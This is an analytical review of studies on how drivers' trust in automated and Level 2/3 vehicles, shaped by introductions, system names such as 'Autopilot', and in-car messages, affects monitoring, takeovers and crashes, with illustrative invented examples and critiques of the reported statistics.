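Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, points out that the assistant that talks to the driver is usually separate from the software that drives the car. The assistant may only observe what the car does, as a passenger would, but it speaks as part of the vehicle. A driver who asks why the car braked may therefore get a plausible guess that sounds like the car's own explanation.

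At the roadworks, Olof might ask his assistant whether it knows about the closed lane. The assistant has received a traffic report and truthfully answers that it does. Olof takes this to mean that the car will steer around the cones, but the steering software has no access to the report and is still following the old lines. His mistake is about system awareness, because he credits the steering with information that only the assistant has.

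Hardin's claim that humanlike agents increase over-reliance comes from a 2025 review by Ban and Jeon, not from an experiment of his own. It is also unclear how to prevent this over-reliance. He cites an experiment in which giving the driving and infotainment systems separate voices made no significant difference to trust. In the smart home studied by Lopez and colleagues, however, separate voices helped people confine their distrust to the lights that failed. Drivers may likewise need to see one part of the car fail before separate voices help them tell its parts apart.

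Hardin proposes testing agents with different degrees of connection to the driving software and telling only some drivers how close the connection is. He would measure trust and perceived risk before and after drivers learn this. If researchers also stopped the simulated drive and asked drivers which lane markings the car was following, they could tell whether the explanation improved drivers' awareness of the car or only lowered their opinion of the agent.

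## What drivers are told before they drive

The most direct way to change what drivers believe about a car is to tell them something about it before they set off. The researchers who have tried this measured trust and other attitudes, but not perceived intelligence. Perceived intelligence may still change along with those attitudes, since a driver who reads that the car rarely needs help could conclude that it is clever.

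### Two introductions to one car

In *Introduction Matters*, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave each of forty people one of two introductions to a simulated Level 3 car, one designed to raise trust and the other to lower it. Each person then spent 17 minutes on a motorway with another task to do. Drivers could choose whether to take over in the first and third of three situations, but in the second they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

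The introductions had three parts, according to FAAC's *Driver Research*, an article by a company that sells driving simulators.

| Part of the introduction | Raised-trust group | Lowered-trust group |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Basics of automated driving, such as sensors and path planning | The same, plus a scene of a routine takeover |
| Written text | A takeover is unlikely but possible | A takeover is possible at any time |
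| Practice drive of about two minutes | A takeover request on an empty road | A takeover request at short notice, to avoid a broken-down vehicle |

The raised-trust group reported moderately more trust. These drivers looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the other task. At the obstacle, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later, during which a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 35 metres. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the lowered-trust group.

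Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* (2019), another simulator maker's article, reports that the six drivers who crashed were 30% of their group, so each group had twenty drivers. If six of the forty would have crashed whatever they had read, the chance of all six being in the same group is about 2%. The size of the effect is much less certain. With groups of twenty, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is 12% to 54% in the group with six crashes and 0% to 17% in the group with none.

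The drivers who crashed were using Level 3 automation, which left them free to look away until the car signaled them to take over. They hit the obstacle despite the signal. Their trust seems to have made them less ready to take over, though Körber and colleagues measured gaze and takeovers and did not test what drivers knew about the road.

### Was it the words?

The practice drive makes the crashes hard to interpret. Shortly before they encountered the obstacle, drivers in the lowered-trust group had avoided a stopped vehicle with little warning. That practice could have made them react faster even if they trusted the car as much as the other drivers did.

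Rehearsal is a poorer explanation for where drivers looked, because knowing how to swerve doesn't keep a driver's eyes on the road. Expecting another emergency might, though, and the fright of the practice drive could have created that expectation without the text. To separate the effects of the text and the rehearsal, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of text and practice drive. If drivers who read the reassuring text but rehearsed the emergency avoided the obstacle as well as the lowered-trust group did, the rehearsal would explain the better avoidance.

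The experiment also had no group with a neutral introduction. FAAC treats the raised-trust drivers as a control group whose existing ideas nobody challenged, which would mean the warnings helped. Realtime Technologies describes them as people who had been reading about the benefits of automation, which would mean the praise did harm. The two readings lead to different advice for car makers.

Accounts of the two optional takeovers disagree about which group took control more often. According to the abstract by Körber and colleagues, the odds of overruling the car were 3.65 times higher in the raised-trust group in the first situation and 5 times higher in the third. Realtime Technologies reports that the lowered-trust group took control 2.5 times more often. The sizes of these differences are compatible. If 10 of 20 drivers in one group take over and 4 of 20 in the other, that is 2.5 times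 as many drivers, and the odds are four times as high (1 to 1 against 1 to 4). One account may therefore have swapped the groups. The company's version seems more plausible, because it would be strange for people who trusted the car more to overrule it more, but the abstract is the researchers' own. Until the discrepancy is resolved, this part of the experiment can't support either prediction.

### Drivers who already trusted the car

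Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, compared high-trust and low-trust drivers without trying to change anyone's trust. In Dalian, China, 48 drivers filled in a 21-item questionnaire about automation. The 24 who scored below the average of 3.33, on a scale from 1 to 5, formed the low-trust group, and the other 24 formed the high-trust group.

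All the drivers then spent half an hour in a simulated car that drove itself along a dull motorway. A tablet in the middle of the steering wheel played either variety shows or the news. Pictures of pedestrians appeared at the sides of the screen every 20 to 100 seconds, and drivers had to brake when they saw one.

The high-trust group rated the drive's mental demand at 3.83 out of 10 and their own effort at 3.96, while the low-trust group gave ratings of 5.58 and 5.63. The high-trust group also looked at the video for longer, missed more pedestrians and braked later.

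The lower workload fits the spare-attention prediction, but these drivers used the attention they saved to watch television rather than their surroundings. In the 2014 Skövde experiment, drivers with a high opinion of the car had no video to watch, and they looked out of the side window more. Which of the two predictions comes true may depend on what else the car gives drivers to do.

The eye data are weaker than the braking data. Over the whole half hour, the groups did not differ significantly in how long they looked at the road ahead (*p* = 0.117). In the first ten minutes, the high-trust group averaged 253 and the low-trust group 348, presumably in seconds. Zhang and colleagues call this difference significant, but its *p* value of 0.060 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

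Pupils widen with mental effort, and Zhang and colleagues report that the high-trust group's pupils were smaller in the first ten minutes but not afterwards. But the test statistic they print for this difference (*F* = 0.536) corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.47, not the 0.0038 beside it. At least one of the two numbers is wrong, so the pupil measurements add little evidence to the workload ratings.

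Zhang's experiment assigned videos to drivers at random, but it did not assign how much they trusted automation. Easy-going people might both trust machines and enjoy television, so trust might not be what made them look away. Körber's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose which introduction each driver received. Everyone in Zhang's experiment had the same practice, which rules out the problem with Körber's. It is hard to think of a single flaw that would explain why trusting drivers monitored less in both experiments.

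The 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman remains an exception, because people in it who generally trusted automation caught more of its failures than people who did not. Zhang's questionnaire also covered automation in general, with statements such as "Automation improves my performance", so differences in the content of the questionnaires cannot easily explain why the two results conflict.

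### Does trust before the drive carry over?

If an introduction works by changing trust, drivers who trust the car more at the start should behave differently once they are moving. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, tested this with 30 young men who had never used driver assistance. The men answered a trust questionnaire and then drove a simulator in Level 4, manual and Level 2 modes. Each automated mode had 20 trials. In five of them, the automation failed and there was a real hazard to brake for.

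The men's trust before the drive did not reliably correlate with where they looked, how well they detected hazards or how quickly they braked. The largest correlation was 0.34, and with 30 people a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant. So the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link.

The choice of measures also made a link with trust harder to find. For each man, Tang and colleagues subtracted the Level 4 result from the Level 2 result and correlated the difference with trust. Suppose high trust makes a driver brake half a second later in both modes. The subtraction removes that delay, so he looks just like a driver whose trust had no effect. The null result therefore shows only that trust did not clearly change the gap between the two modes.

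Tang and colleagues treat gaze, pupil size and braking as signs of "situational trust", a driver's moment-to-moment trust. But the differences in gaze, hazard detection and braking speed were almost unrelated, with no correlation above 0.14. If all three reflected one underlying attitude, they should have been at least slightly correlated. It seems safer to describe them as measures of monitoring and reliance, and to measure trust separately.

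More oddly, the men who trusted other people more said they trusted the automation less (a correlation of −0.42), yet they braked more slowly at Level 2. Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency". The finding needs repeating, because the sample was small and there were many possible comparisons, but it is another case in which someone predicting a driver's behaviour from his answers would get it wrong.

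Tang and colleagues also gave the men different instructions for the two modes. For Level 2, they told the men to keep their hands on the wheel and monitor the system. For Level 4, they said the system handled everything. The men were better at telling real hazards from false alarms at Level 2, scoring 0.81 on a measure where 0 is guessing, against 0.28 at Level 4. The instruction to monitor the system may explain the difference. But every man drove the Level 4 mode first and the Level 2 mode last, and the two modes showed their information in different places, so practice and display design could also explain it.

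### One adjective

Changing a single word seems to have much less effect than changing a whole introduction. Dorsch and Deroy's online study, *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), involved no driving. Its 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then judged three short stories about AI that assists a driver and rated the technology.

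The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI, how accountable they held it, or how confident they would feel using it. Of eight ratings of the technology, two were higher with the label "trustworthy": that the AI would be easy to learn (*p* = 0.048) and that it cares about people's well-being (*p* = 0.003). The usual correction for eight tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.006, which only the well-being rating meets.

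Even that result may partly reflect what participants had just read. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that the text on trustworthy AI stated that such systems should care about ethical norms, so participants who answered that the AI cares may have been repeating the text.

The rating closest to perceived intelligence was whether automotive AI is competent in its field, and the label "trustworthy" did not significantly change it (*p* = 0.795). The label did make the technology seem kinder, but drivers would not obviously watch a car less because it seemed kind, so this experiment gives little reason to worry about the word. The experiment also compared two words of praise, and neither group read anything like the warning in Körber's lowered-trust text.

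### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

A system's name is part of what drivers are told about it, and they hear it repeatedly. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on the names of five Level 2 systems, without mentioning the makers or describing the systems. For "Autopilot", 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

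These answers did not match what the systems could do. Cadillac's Super Cruise was designed for driving with the hands off the wheel, yet fewer people thought that was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel. However, the survey can't separate the effect of a system's name from the effect of its reputation. Many respondents must have seen news reports or videos about Autopilot, which may have influenced their answers. A cleaner test would present the same made-up system under several made-up names. The survey also recorded only what people considered safe, so it doesn't show whether those who thought a nap would be fine would actually take one.

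In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*, a DMV statement reprinted by SCVNews, lists the disputed wording. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV argued that the cars could not drive themselves then and still cannot.

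An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025, as it announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

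The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". By then Tesla had changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

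Tesla still disputes the finding. In a court filing on 13 February 2026, it asked the court to reverse the order and allow it to use both names again, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous".

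Tesla's argument depends on an accurate warning cancelling the effect of a misleading name. Körber's experiment gives some reason to think that such a warning may do little when everything around it is reassuring. The drivers in the raised-trust group had read, accurately, that a takeover was unlikely but possible, and had practised one on an empty road. Six of the twenty still crashed.

The judge had to decide whether the names misled consumers, not whether drivers who believed them watched the road less, so the ruling is not evidence about monitoring. We can't isolate the name's effect by studying Autopilot crashes either, because every driver in them also had experience with the car.

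A separate suit by Tesla buyers in California ran into the same difficulty. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a class. The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Researchers know exactly what each driver in a simulator study has read, but hardly anyone knows this about drivers on the road.

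### Do the words wear off?

A few weeks of driving can replace the expectations a driver got from a leaflet, but how far they do so depends on what the driver experiences in that time. An invented example illustrates this.

Suppose that one leaflet tells Karin the car fails in one of every 2,000 ten-second stretches, and another tells Olof it fails in one of every 40,000. The true figure is one in 5,000. Both give their leaflet the same weight as 2,000 stretches of their own driving, or about five and a half hours. After *n* stretches with *f* failures, a driver who started with the belief *p*₀ will believe that the probability of failure is

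(2,000 × *p*₀ + *f*) ÷ (2,000 + *n*)

The times between looks come from the rule *p* × *C* > *c*, where a missed failure (*C*) is again 10,000 times as bad as the effort of a look (*c*).

| Invented example | Karin's belief | Karin looks every | Olof's belief | Olof looks every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before driving | 1 in 2,000 | 2 seconds | 1 in 40,000 | 40 seconds |
| After 14 hours without a failure | 1 in 7,000 | 7 seconds | 1 in 140,000 | 140 seconds |
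| Just after a first failure at that point | 1 in 3,500 | 3.5 seconds | 1 in 6,700 | 6.7 seconds |

After fourteen uneventful hours, both drivers trust the car more, but Karin still checks it twenty times as often as Olof. A single failure removes most of this difference, and both then check about every five seconds, which is the correct interval. Experience therefore corrects the leaflet's effect only when the car fails, and Olof is checking it every 140 seconds when it does.

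A single failure would have outweighed the leaflet if Olof had barely believed it, but even several would hardly have changed his mind if he had given it as much weight as a thousand hours of experience. Researchers would have to measure how much weight he gave it, and a 17-minute drive is too short for that.

Körber's experiment offers a small clue, because the groups still differed in how often they overruled the car in the third situation, after everyone had been through the dangerous one. The odds ratio had risen from 3.65 to 5, so the gap had not closed, whichever group overruled it more often. With forty drivers, the rise could be chance. A takeover request also differs from a failure, since the car had done what the introduction said it might do.

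In Zhang's experiment, the differences faded within half an hour. High-trust drivers missed more pedestrians than the other group in the first ten minutes with either kind of video and in the second ten minutes with the news, but not in the last ten. The two groups' trust scores also moved closer together. Some of that would have happened without any drive, because Zhang and colleagues had formed the groups from the first score, and people who score unusually high on a questionnaire tend to score nearer the average the next time. This can't fully explain why the difference in missed pedestrians disappeared, but tiredness or boredom might.

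Drivers can also forget what experience has taught them. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) describes an experiment in which people completed three simulated drives at Level 3, the last of which included an automation failure. Their trust dropped at once and then recovered fully. They also monitored more when the failure began, but not for long. Realtime Technologies quotes an earlier study in which two participants fell asleep, or at least closed their eyes for several seconds, after two takeovers. Olof, in the invented example, never forgets a failure, but a real driver who forgets one would drift back towards looking every minute or two, even without a brochure to encourage him.

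## Drivers who watched the hazard and did not act

In Körber's experiment, the drivers who trusted the car more also looked at the road less, so a car that made them look up might have prevented the crashes. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tried such a car on a test track near Gothenburg. It reminded drivers to watch the road, and they mostly did, but 21 of 76 still hit an obstacle in their lane. The researchers asked drivers how much they had trusted the car and what they had expected it to do, but not how intelligent it seemed.

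### Half an hour behind another Volvo

All 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, though none developed automation or drove test cars for a living. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and kept a constant distance behind a second XC90, which a robot drove at up to 70 kilometres an hour. There was no other traffic. Two researchers rode along, one as a backup driver.

After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around either a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag, which left the driver behind about three seconds to avoid it. Drivers could also have seen the obstacle briefly 11 to 14 seconds before they reached it, until the car in front hid it again.

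| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | Supervise a "self-driving car" | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | Half-hour class, with videos of situations the car could not handle |
| Reminders | None | Watch the road | Watch the road; for half the drivers, also hold the wheel |
| Obstacle | Balloon car | Rubbish bag | Balloon car or rubbish bag |
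| Did the car brake by itself? | Yes | No | No |
| Drivers who crashed | None | 5 (31%) | 16 (27%) |

Without reminders, drivers supervised the car badly. In Experiment 1, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the car reached the obstacle, a balloon. The car braked two seconds before it would have hit the balloon, and only one driver had steered by then. The other 29 would not necessarily have crashed, because in the later experiments even drivers who reported low trust typically began to steer only 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and none of them crashed.

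In Experiments 2 and 3, a researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered a reminder whenever the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, these drivers had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in Experiment 1.

In the Experiment 3 class, held up to two weeks before the drive, instructors explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer. Sixteen of the 60 drivers still crashed in that situation. The class may have prevented some crashes, but there is no crash rate for drivers given minimal instructions to compare with, because the car in Experiment 1 braked for them.

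Having to hold the wheel made no clear difference either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15 percentage points fewer crashes to 28 more, so a moderate benefit is possible. Seven of the nine already had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

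### Right about the road, wrong about the car

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the videos of the 76 drivers in Experiments 2 and 3. All but one watched the road continuously for the last two seconds before the obstacle. In interviews, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

In Endsley's terms, these drivers had perceived the obstacle, but their projection, the third level, was wrong. They expected the car to brake or steer around it because they misunderstood what the car could detect. Their system awareness was at fault, so a driver who could describe the road perfectly could still have crashed. Bainbridge's argument about overruling a computer had suggested this possibility.

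Some drivers may also have failed to perceive the hazard, at least at first. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle before the car in front swerved, although their eyes had been pointing towards it when it first came into view. Victor and colleagues consider inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view, but argue that the drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly. Their argument explains the last three seconds better than it explains why drivers missed the obstacle when it first appeared. In Experiment 3, six of the 16 drivers who crashed also looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash.

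The interviews with drivers who avoided the obstacle are harder to interpret because the paper seems, from the context, to be missing a "not". Pipkorn and colleagues write that 74% of these drivers "did expect or were uncertain about" an intervention by the car, which would make their expectations similar to those of the drivers who crashed. But they later write that most low-trust drivers did not expect the car to act.

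### Waiting for the car to act

After the encounter, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it on a scale from 1 to 7. Pipkorn and colleagues compared the 46 drivers who reported high trust with the 26 who reported low trust, leaving out the four whose ratings were in the middle.

| Median time before the obstacle | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| First visible sign of surprise | 7.3 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
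| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 2.4 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Start of steering | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Drivers who crashed | 0 of 26 | 21 of 46 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers steered 0.8 seconds later. A car at 70 kilometres an hour travels about 16 metres in that time.

Expecting the car to act could cause this delay. Suppose that Karin and Olof both see the bag three seconds before they would reach it, and that a driver must start steering with at least 0.8 seconds left to miss it. Karin expects nothing from the car and steers with 1.9 seconds left. Olof expects the car to swerve with at least 1.2 seconds left. When it doesn't, he needs half a second to react, so he starts steering with 0.7 seconds left. Although he has watched the bag the whole time, he steers two metres too late and hits it.

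Pipkorn and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on what drivers predict they will see. An obstacle appears to grow as the car approaches it. Drivers act when it grows faster than they predicted, and a driver who expects the car to brake on its own will tolerate more growth before acting. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning behind a braking car. Drivers using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which does not respond to traffic.

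In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising a Level 2 car also reacted to hazards later than drivers who were steering. Automation had little consistent effect on when drivers first looked at the hazard. However, people who are already steering have less to do before they can swerve, so wrong expectations may not explain the whole delay.

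Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the trust ratings are limited because drivers gave them after they knew whether they had crashed. A driver who saw the car heading for the bag and grabbed the wheel had just learned that the car would not act, and may have reported low trust because of that. High trust also does not fully explain the crashes, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. These 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

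### What a faultless drive teaches

Some of the drivers who crashed, when asked why they had trusted the car, mentioned how steadily it had kept its lane and its distance. One said it had "acted error-free during the drive thus far". Olof made the same kind of inference from the merging van. This inference may involve a belief that the car is intelligent, but it doesn't have to. Two drivers in Experiment 2 said the technology had to handle such situations or it was not ready for use. That is an expectation about what a car maker would sell, which a driver could hold even if he thought the car was stupid.

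An older experiment suggests that steady performance alone can make people miss an automated system's failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people do four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the routine missed.

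Some of those people had a routine that was consistently poor, so a high opinion of the automation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A routine that keeps changing may remind people to check it. The Volvo never changed in this way, and its drivers met the obstacle after 30 minutes, well after the effect had appeared in the 1993 study.

But the 1993 result doesn't fully explain the crashes in Gothenburg. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had nothing to do except monitor the system caught failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The Volvo drivers also had nothing else to do, and they were looking at the obstacle, so their mistake was closer to automation bias than to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on both problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that training and instructions cannot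 prevent automation bias, which fits the result of the half-hour class.

In Experiment 2, the car drifted slowly into the next lane after about 15 minutes, a mistake that might have lowered drivers' expectations. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or that trust recovers within 15 minutes. Another possibility is that the drift made the car seem able to correct its own mistakes, because it steered back on its own after 8 to 18 seconds if the driver did nothing. This explanation would be stronger if the drivers who ignored the drift were mostly the ones who later hit the bag.

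Drivers can also come to trust a car more after it has reached its limits several times. In *Trust in Automation – Before and After the Experience of Take-over Scenarios* (Gold, Körber and colleagues, 2015), 72 people aged 19 to 79 drove a simulated Level 3 car at 120 kilometres an hour and took over three times. They reported more trust after the drive than before it. In *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2015), takeover requests lowered trust only temporarily among 80 German and Chinese drivers, who trusted the car more at the end of the drive than at the start.

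One reason may be that a takeover request shows drivers that the car can detect when it has reached its limits. Expecting a warning is reasonable at Level 3 but dangerous at Level 2, where the car may not detect the problem. The Volvo gave none for the bag, so a driver who had learned to wait for a warning would have waited too long.

### Did drivers think the crash was harmless?

Experiment 2 took place on a test track, and several drivers said that the situation was a controlled test and that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five drivers who crashed said they had decided not to intervene. On a real road, too, a driver might reasonably choose to hit a rubbish bag rather than swerve into the oncoming lane.

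If this were the main reason for the crashes, drivers should have been more willing to hit the bag than the car. In Experiment 3, eight of the 30 drivers who met the bag hit it, and so did eight of the 30 who met the car. This comparison is only a partial answer, because the car was a balloon and did not look real. All but one of the drivers who met the balloon car at least tried to steer, compared with 25 of those who met the bag, so a few may have taken the bag less seriously. The interviews give a better answer, because 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act, which is not how someone would describe deliberately letting their own car carry on.

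Drivers may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The stated purpose was to evaluate their experience of autonomous driving, and a participant could take that to mean letting the car drive. Some who crashed in Experiment 2 said they had been unsure what a supervisor should do. The researchers had told drivers in every experiment that they could override the car at any time, and those in Experiment 3 had seen videos of drivers doing so. But a backup driver sat behind them, and they may have assumed he would step in if the danger were real.

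Victor and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether similar results would appear in ordinary traffic, which they say is true of almost any simulator or test-track experiment. Pipkorn and colleagues add that a more realistic obstacle would put participants at risk. The crash rate of 28% is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on a motorway. The experiments also had no group that drove by hand, so some drivers might have hit the obstacle even without automation. In Lu's video experiment, people had no automation to rely on. They rated scenes with a stopping car as clearly more dangerous than other scenes, yet often chose the wrong manoeuvre.

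These objections don't undermine the more important finding that drivers can look at a hazard and still leave the car to handle it, despite working reminders and explicit instructions.

### What a camera can confirm

Many Level 2 cars use a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road, but this check can fail. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examines two fatal crashes from 2024. In both, a Ford using the Level 2 system BlueCruise hit a stationary car moments after the vehicle ahead had swerved around it, much as on the test track. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered to avoid the crash.

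One of the drivers had been looking repeatedly at the car's central screen, and each brief glance at the road could reset the timer in Ford's monitoring system. The other driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using her phone. The NTSB found that the camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same direction. It wants monitoring systems to add up short glances away from the road and to detect whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, an article on CarComplaints.com.

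Both improvements would help with drivers who are not watching the road. They would not have helped the five drivers who hit the bag in Experiment 2, because those drivers looked at the road throughout the last five seconds. A more accurate camera would not have helped either, since a person was already judging their gaze from the video.

Gaze over a longer period may reveal more. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) analysed where the test-track drivers had looked during the half hour before the obstacle. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, they found three patterns that went with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, keeping the gaze fixed on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders. A system that checked only whether drivers looked ahead would detect the first pattern but classify the second as attentive.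 Looking at the road too little was the most common pattern, found in 70% of the drivers who crashed. The usefulness of a warning would also depend on how many of the drivers who avoided the obstacle had looked away just as much.

For the same reason, researchers cannot treat a high monitoring ratio as evidence of good awareness. They would have to ask drivers about the car as well as the road. In a simulator, they could freeze the drive just after the bag comes into view and ask, "What will your car do when it reaches the bag?" A driver who answers that it will steer around the bag has a wrong projection, even if he can correctly describe the bag, the lane and the car in front.

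*System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), a European patent application, proposes estimating the current risk that a driver expects more of the automation than it can do. Any such estimate has to be based on the driver's behaviour, because he can't be asked mid-drive what he expects. But a driver who is calmly watching the road may look the same whether he is ready to steer or waiting for the car to do it.

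## Displays that show what the car detects and how sure it is

The drivers who hit the obstacle in Gothenburg were mostly watching the road but had the wrong idea of what the car would do. A car maker can try to correct that idea during the drive with displays that show what the car has detected, why it is acting as it is, or how likely it is to need help. Researchers who tested such displays mostly measured trust, awareness and takeovers. Only one team asked whether the car seemed intelligent, and "intelligent" was one of four adjectives on the team's list.

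When a voice says "Stopped vehicle ahead", the driver learns something about the road, but also gets evidence that the car can detect stopped vehicles. The message can therefore make the driver more aware and also make the car seem more intelligent, which gives the driver less reason to check it. Checking less is over-trust unless the car detects the next stopped vehicle too. To find out whether a display improves calibration, researchers have to test it with a system that is sometimes wrong or close to its limits.

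### A voice that was always right

In an experiment by Petersen and colleagues, a voice told drivers about stopped vehicles and never made a mistake. Its messages raised trust both with and without instructions on what to do, but only the messages with instructions raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness.

Each of the three trips lasted about ten minutes and included four stopped vehicles, two or three of them in the driver's lane. One trip had no messages. The fuller message ended with "Take control now" if the stopped vehicle was in the driver's lane and "No action needed" if it wasn't.

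The plain announcement may have failed to raise awareness because it came too late. It played about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, but drivers on those trips took control after eight seconds on average, so many of them must have seen the vehicle before the announcement.

Drivers also had a reason to look away, because they earned a point for each letter they found on the touchscreen. They lost 15 points for coming within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 for a collision or an automatic emergency stop. They found about 145 letters per trip, or one every four seconds, so the penalty for an emergency stop equalled the points from about 100 seconds of searching. With the fuller messages, they changed lanes an average of 85 metres from the stopped vehicle, just outside the penalty distance.

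Overall, drivers who trusted the car more did not find significantly more letters, but the link between trust and the number of letters found became stronger as the messages became fuller. Petersen and colleagues conclude that a driver who trusts the car can concentrate on another task only if something indicates when to stop doing it. They report that trust made little difference when the voice merely announced the vehicle, but their statistical model seems to treat the three trips as equal steps on one scale. If so, it can't show at which step trust began to matter.

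Drivers can also obey "Take control now" without understanding the traffic. The experiment shows that drivers make use of a reliable voice, but it does not show whether they would notice if the voice were unreliable.

### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared messages about what a car was doing with messages about why. For about half an hour, 64 students drove a simulated car that took over only to brake in an emergency. About a second before it braked, one group heard a voice say "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead" and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard no message.

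Afterwards, students rated from 1 to 10 how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. Koo and colleagues combined the four ratings into an acceptance score, which averaged 24.3 among students who heard a reason and 21.4 among the others. These scores are evidently sums, so the average rating per word was about 6.1 for the first group and 5.3 for the second. This is some evidence that giving a reason makes a car seem more intelligent, but Koo and colleagues do not report the ratings for each word, and the whole difference could come from "helpful".

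Students who heard only "Car is braking" strayed over the edge of the road most often, an average of 2.8 times, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both parts of the message. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing the car's action makes drivers feel that the car is in charge, so they become passive. The Gothenburg drivers who waited for their car to act seem to have felt something similar. But Koo and colleagues did not ask the students whether they thought the car was in charge, and the messages had a significant effect on only one of the six driving measures, how often drivers strayed over the road's edge.

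Koo and colleagues also conclude that the combined message was the safest but made students the most anxious. The published scores do not support the claim about anxiety. They write that a higher score means more positive feelings, yet the students they describe as feeling worst scored 15.6, and those they describe as feeling best scored 11.8. Either a higher score actually meant more negative feelings, or the students liked the combined message.

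Whenever the car in this experiment braked, there was a real hazard, so students who accepted the car more readily were not over-trusting it. There were also always good reasons for what the navigation aid did in the 2018 Skövde experiment.

### An explanation for each level of awareness

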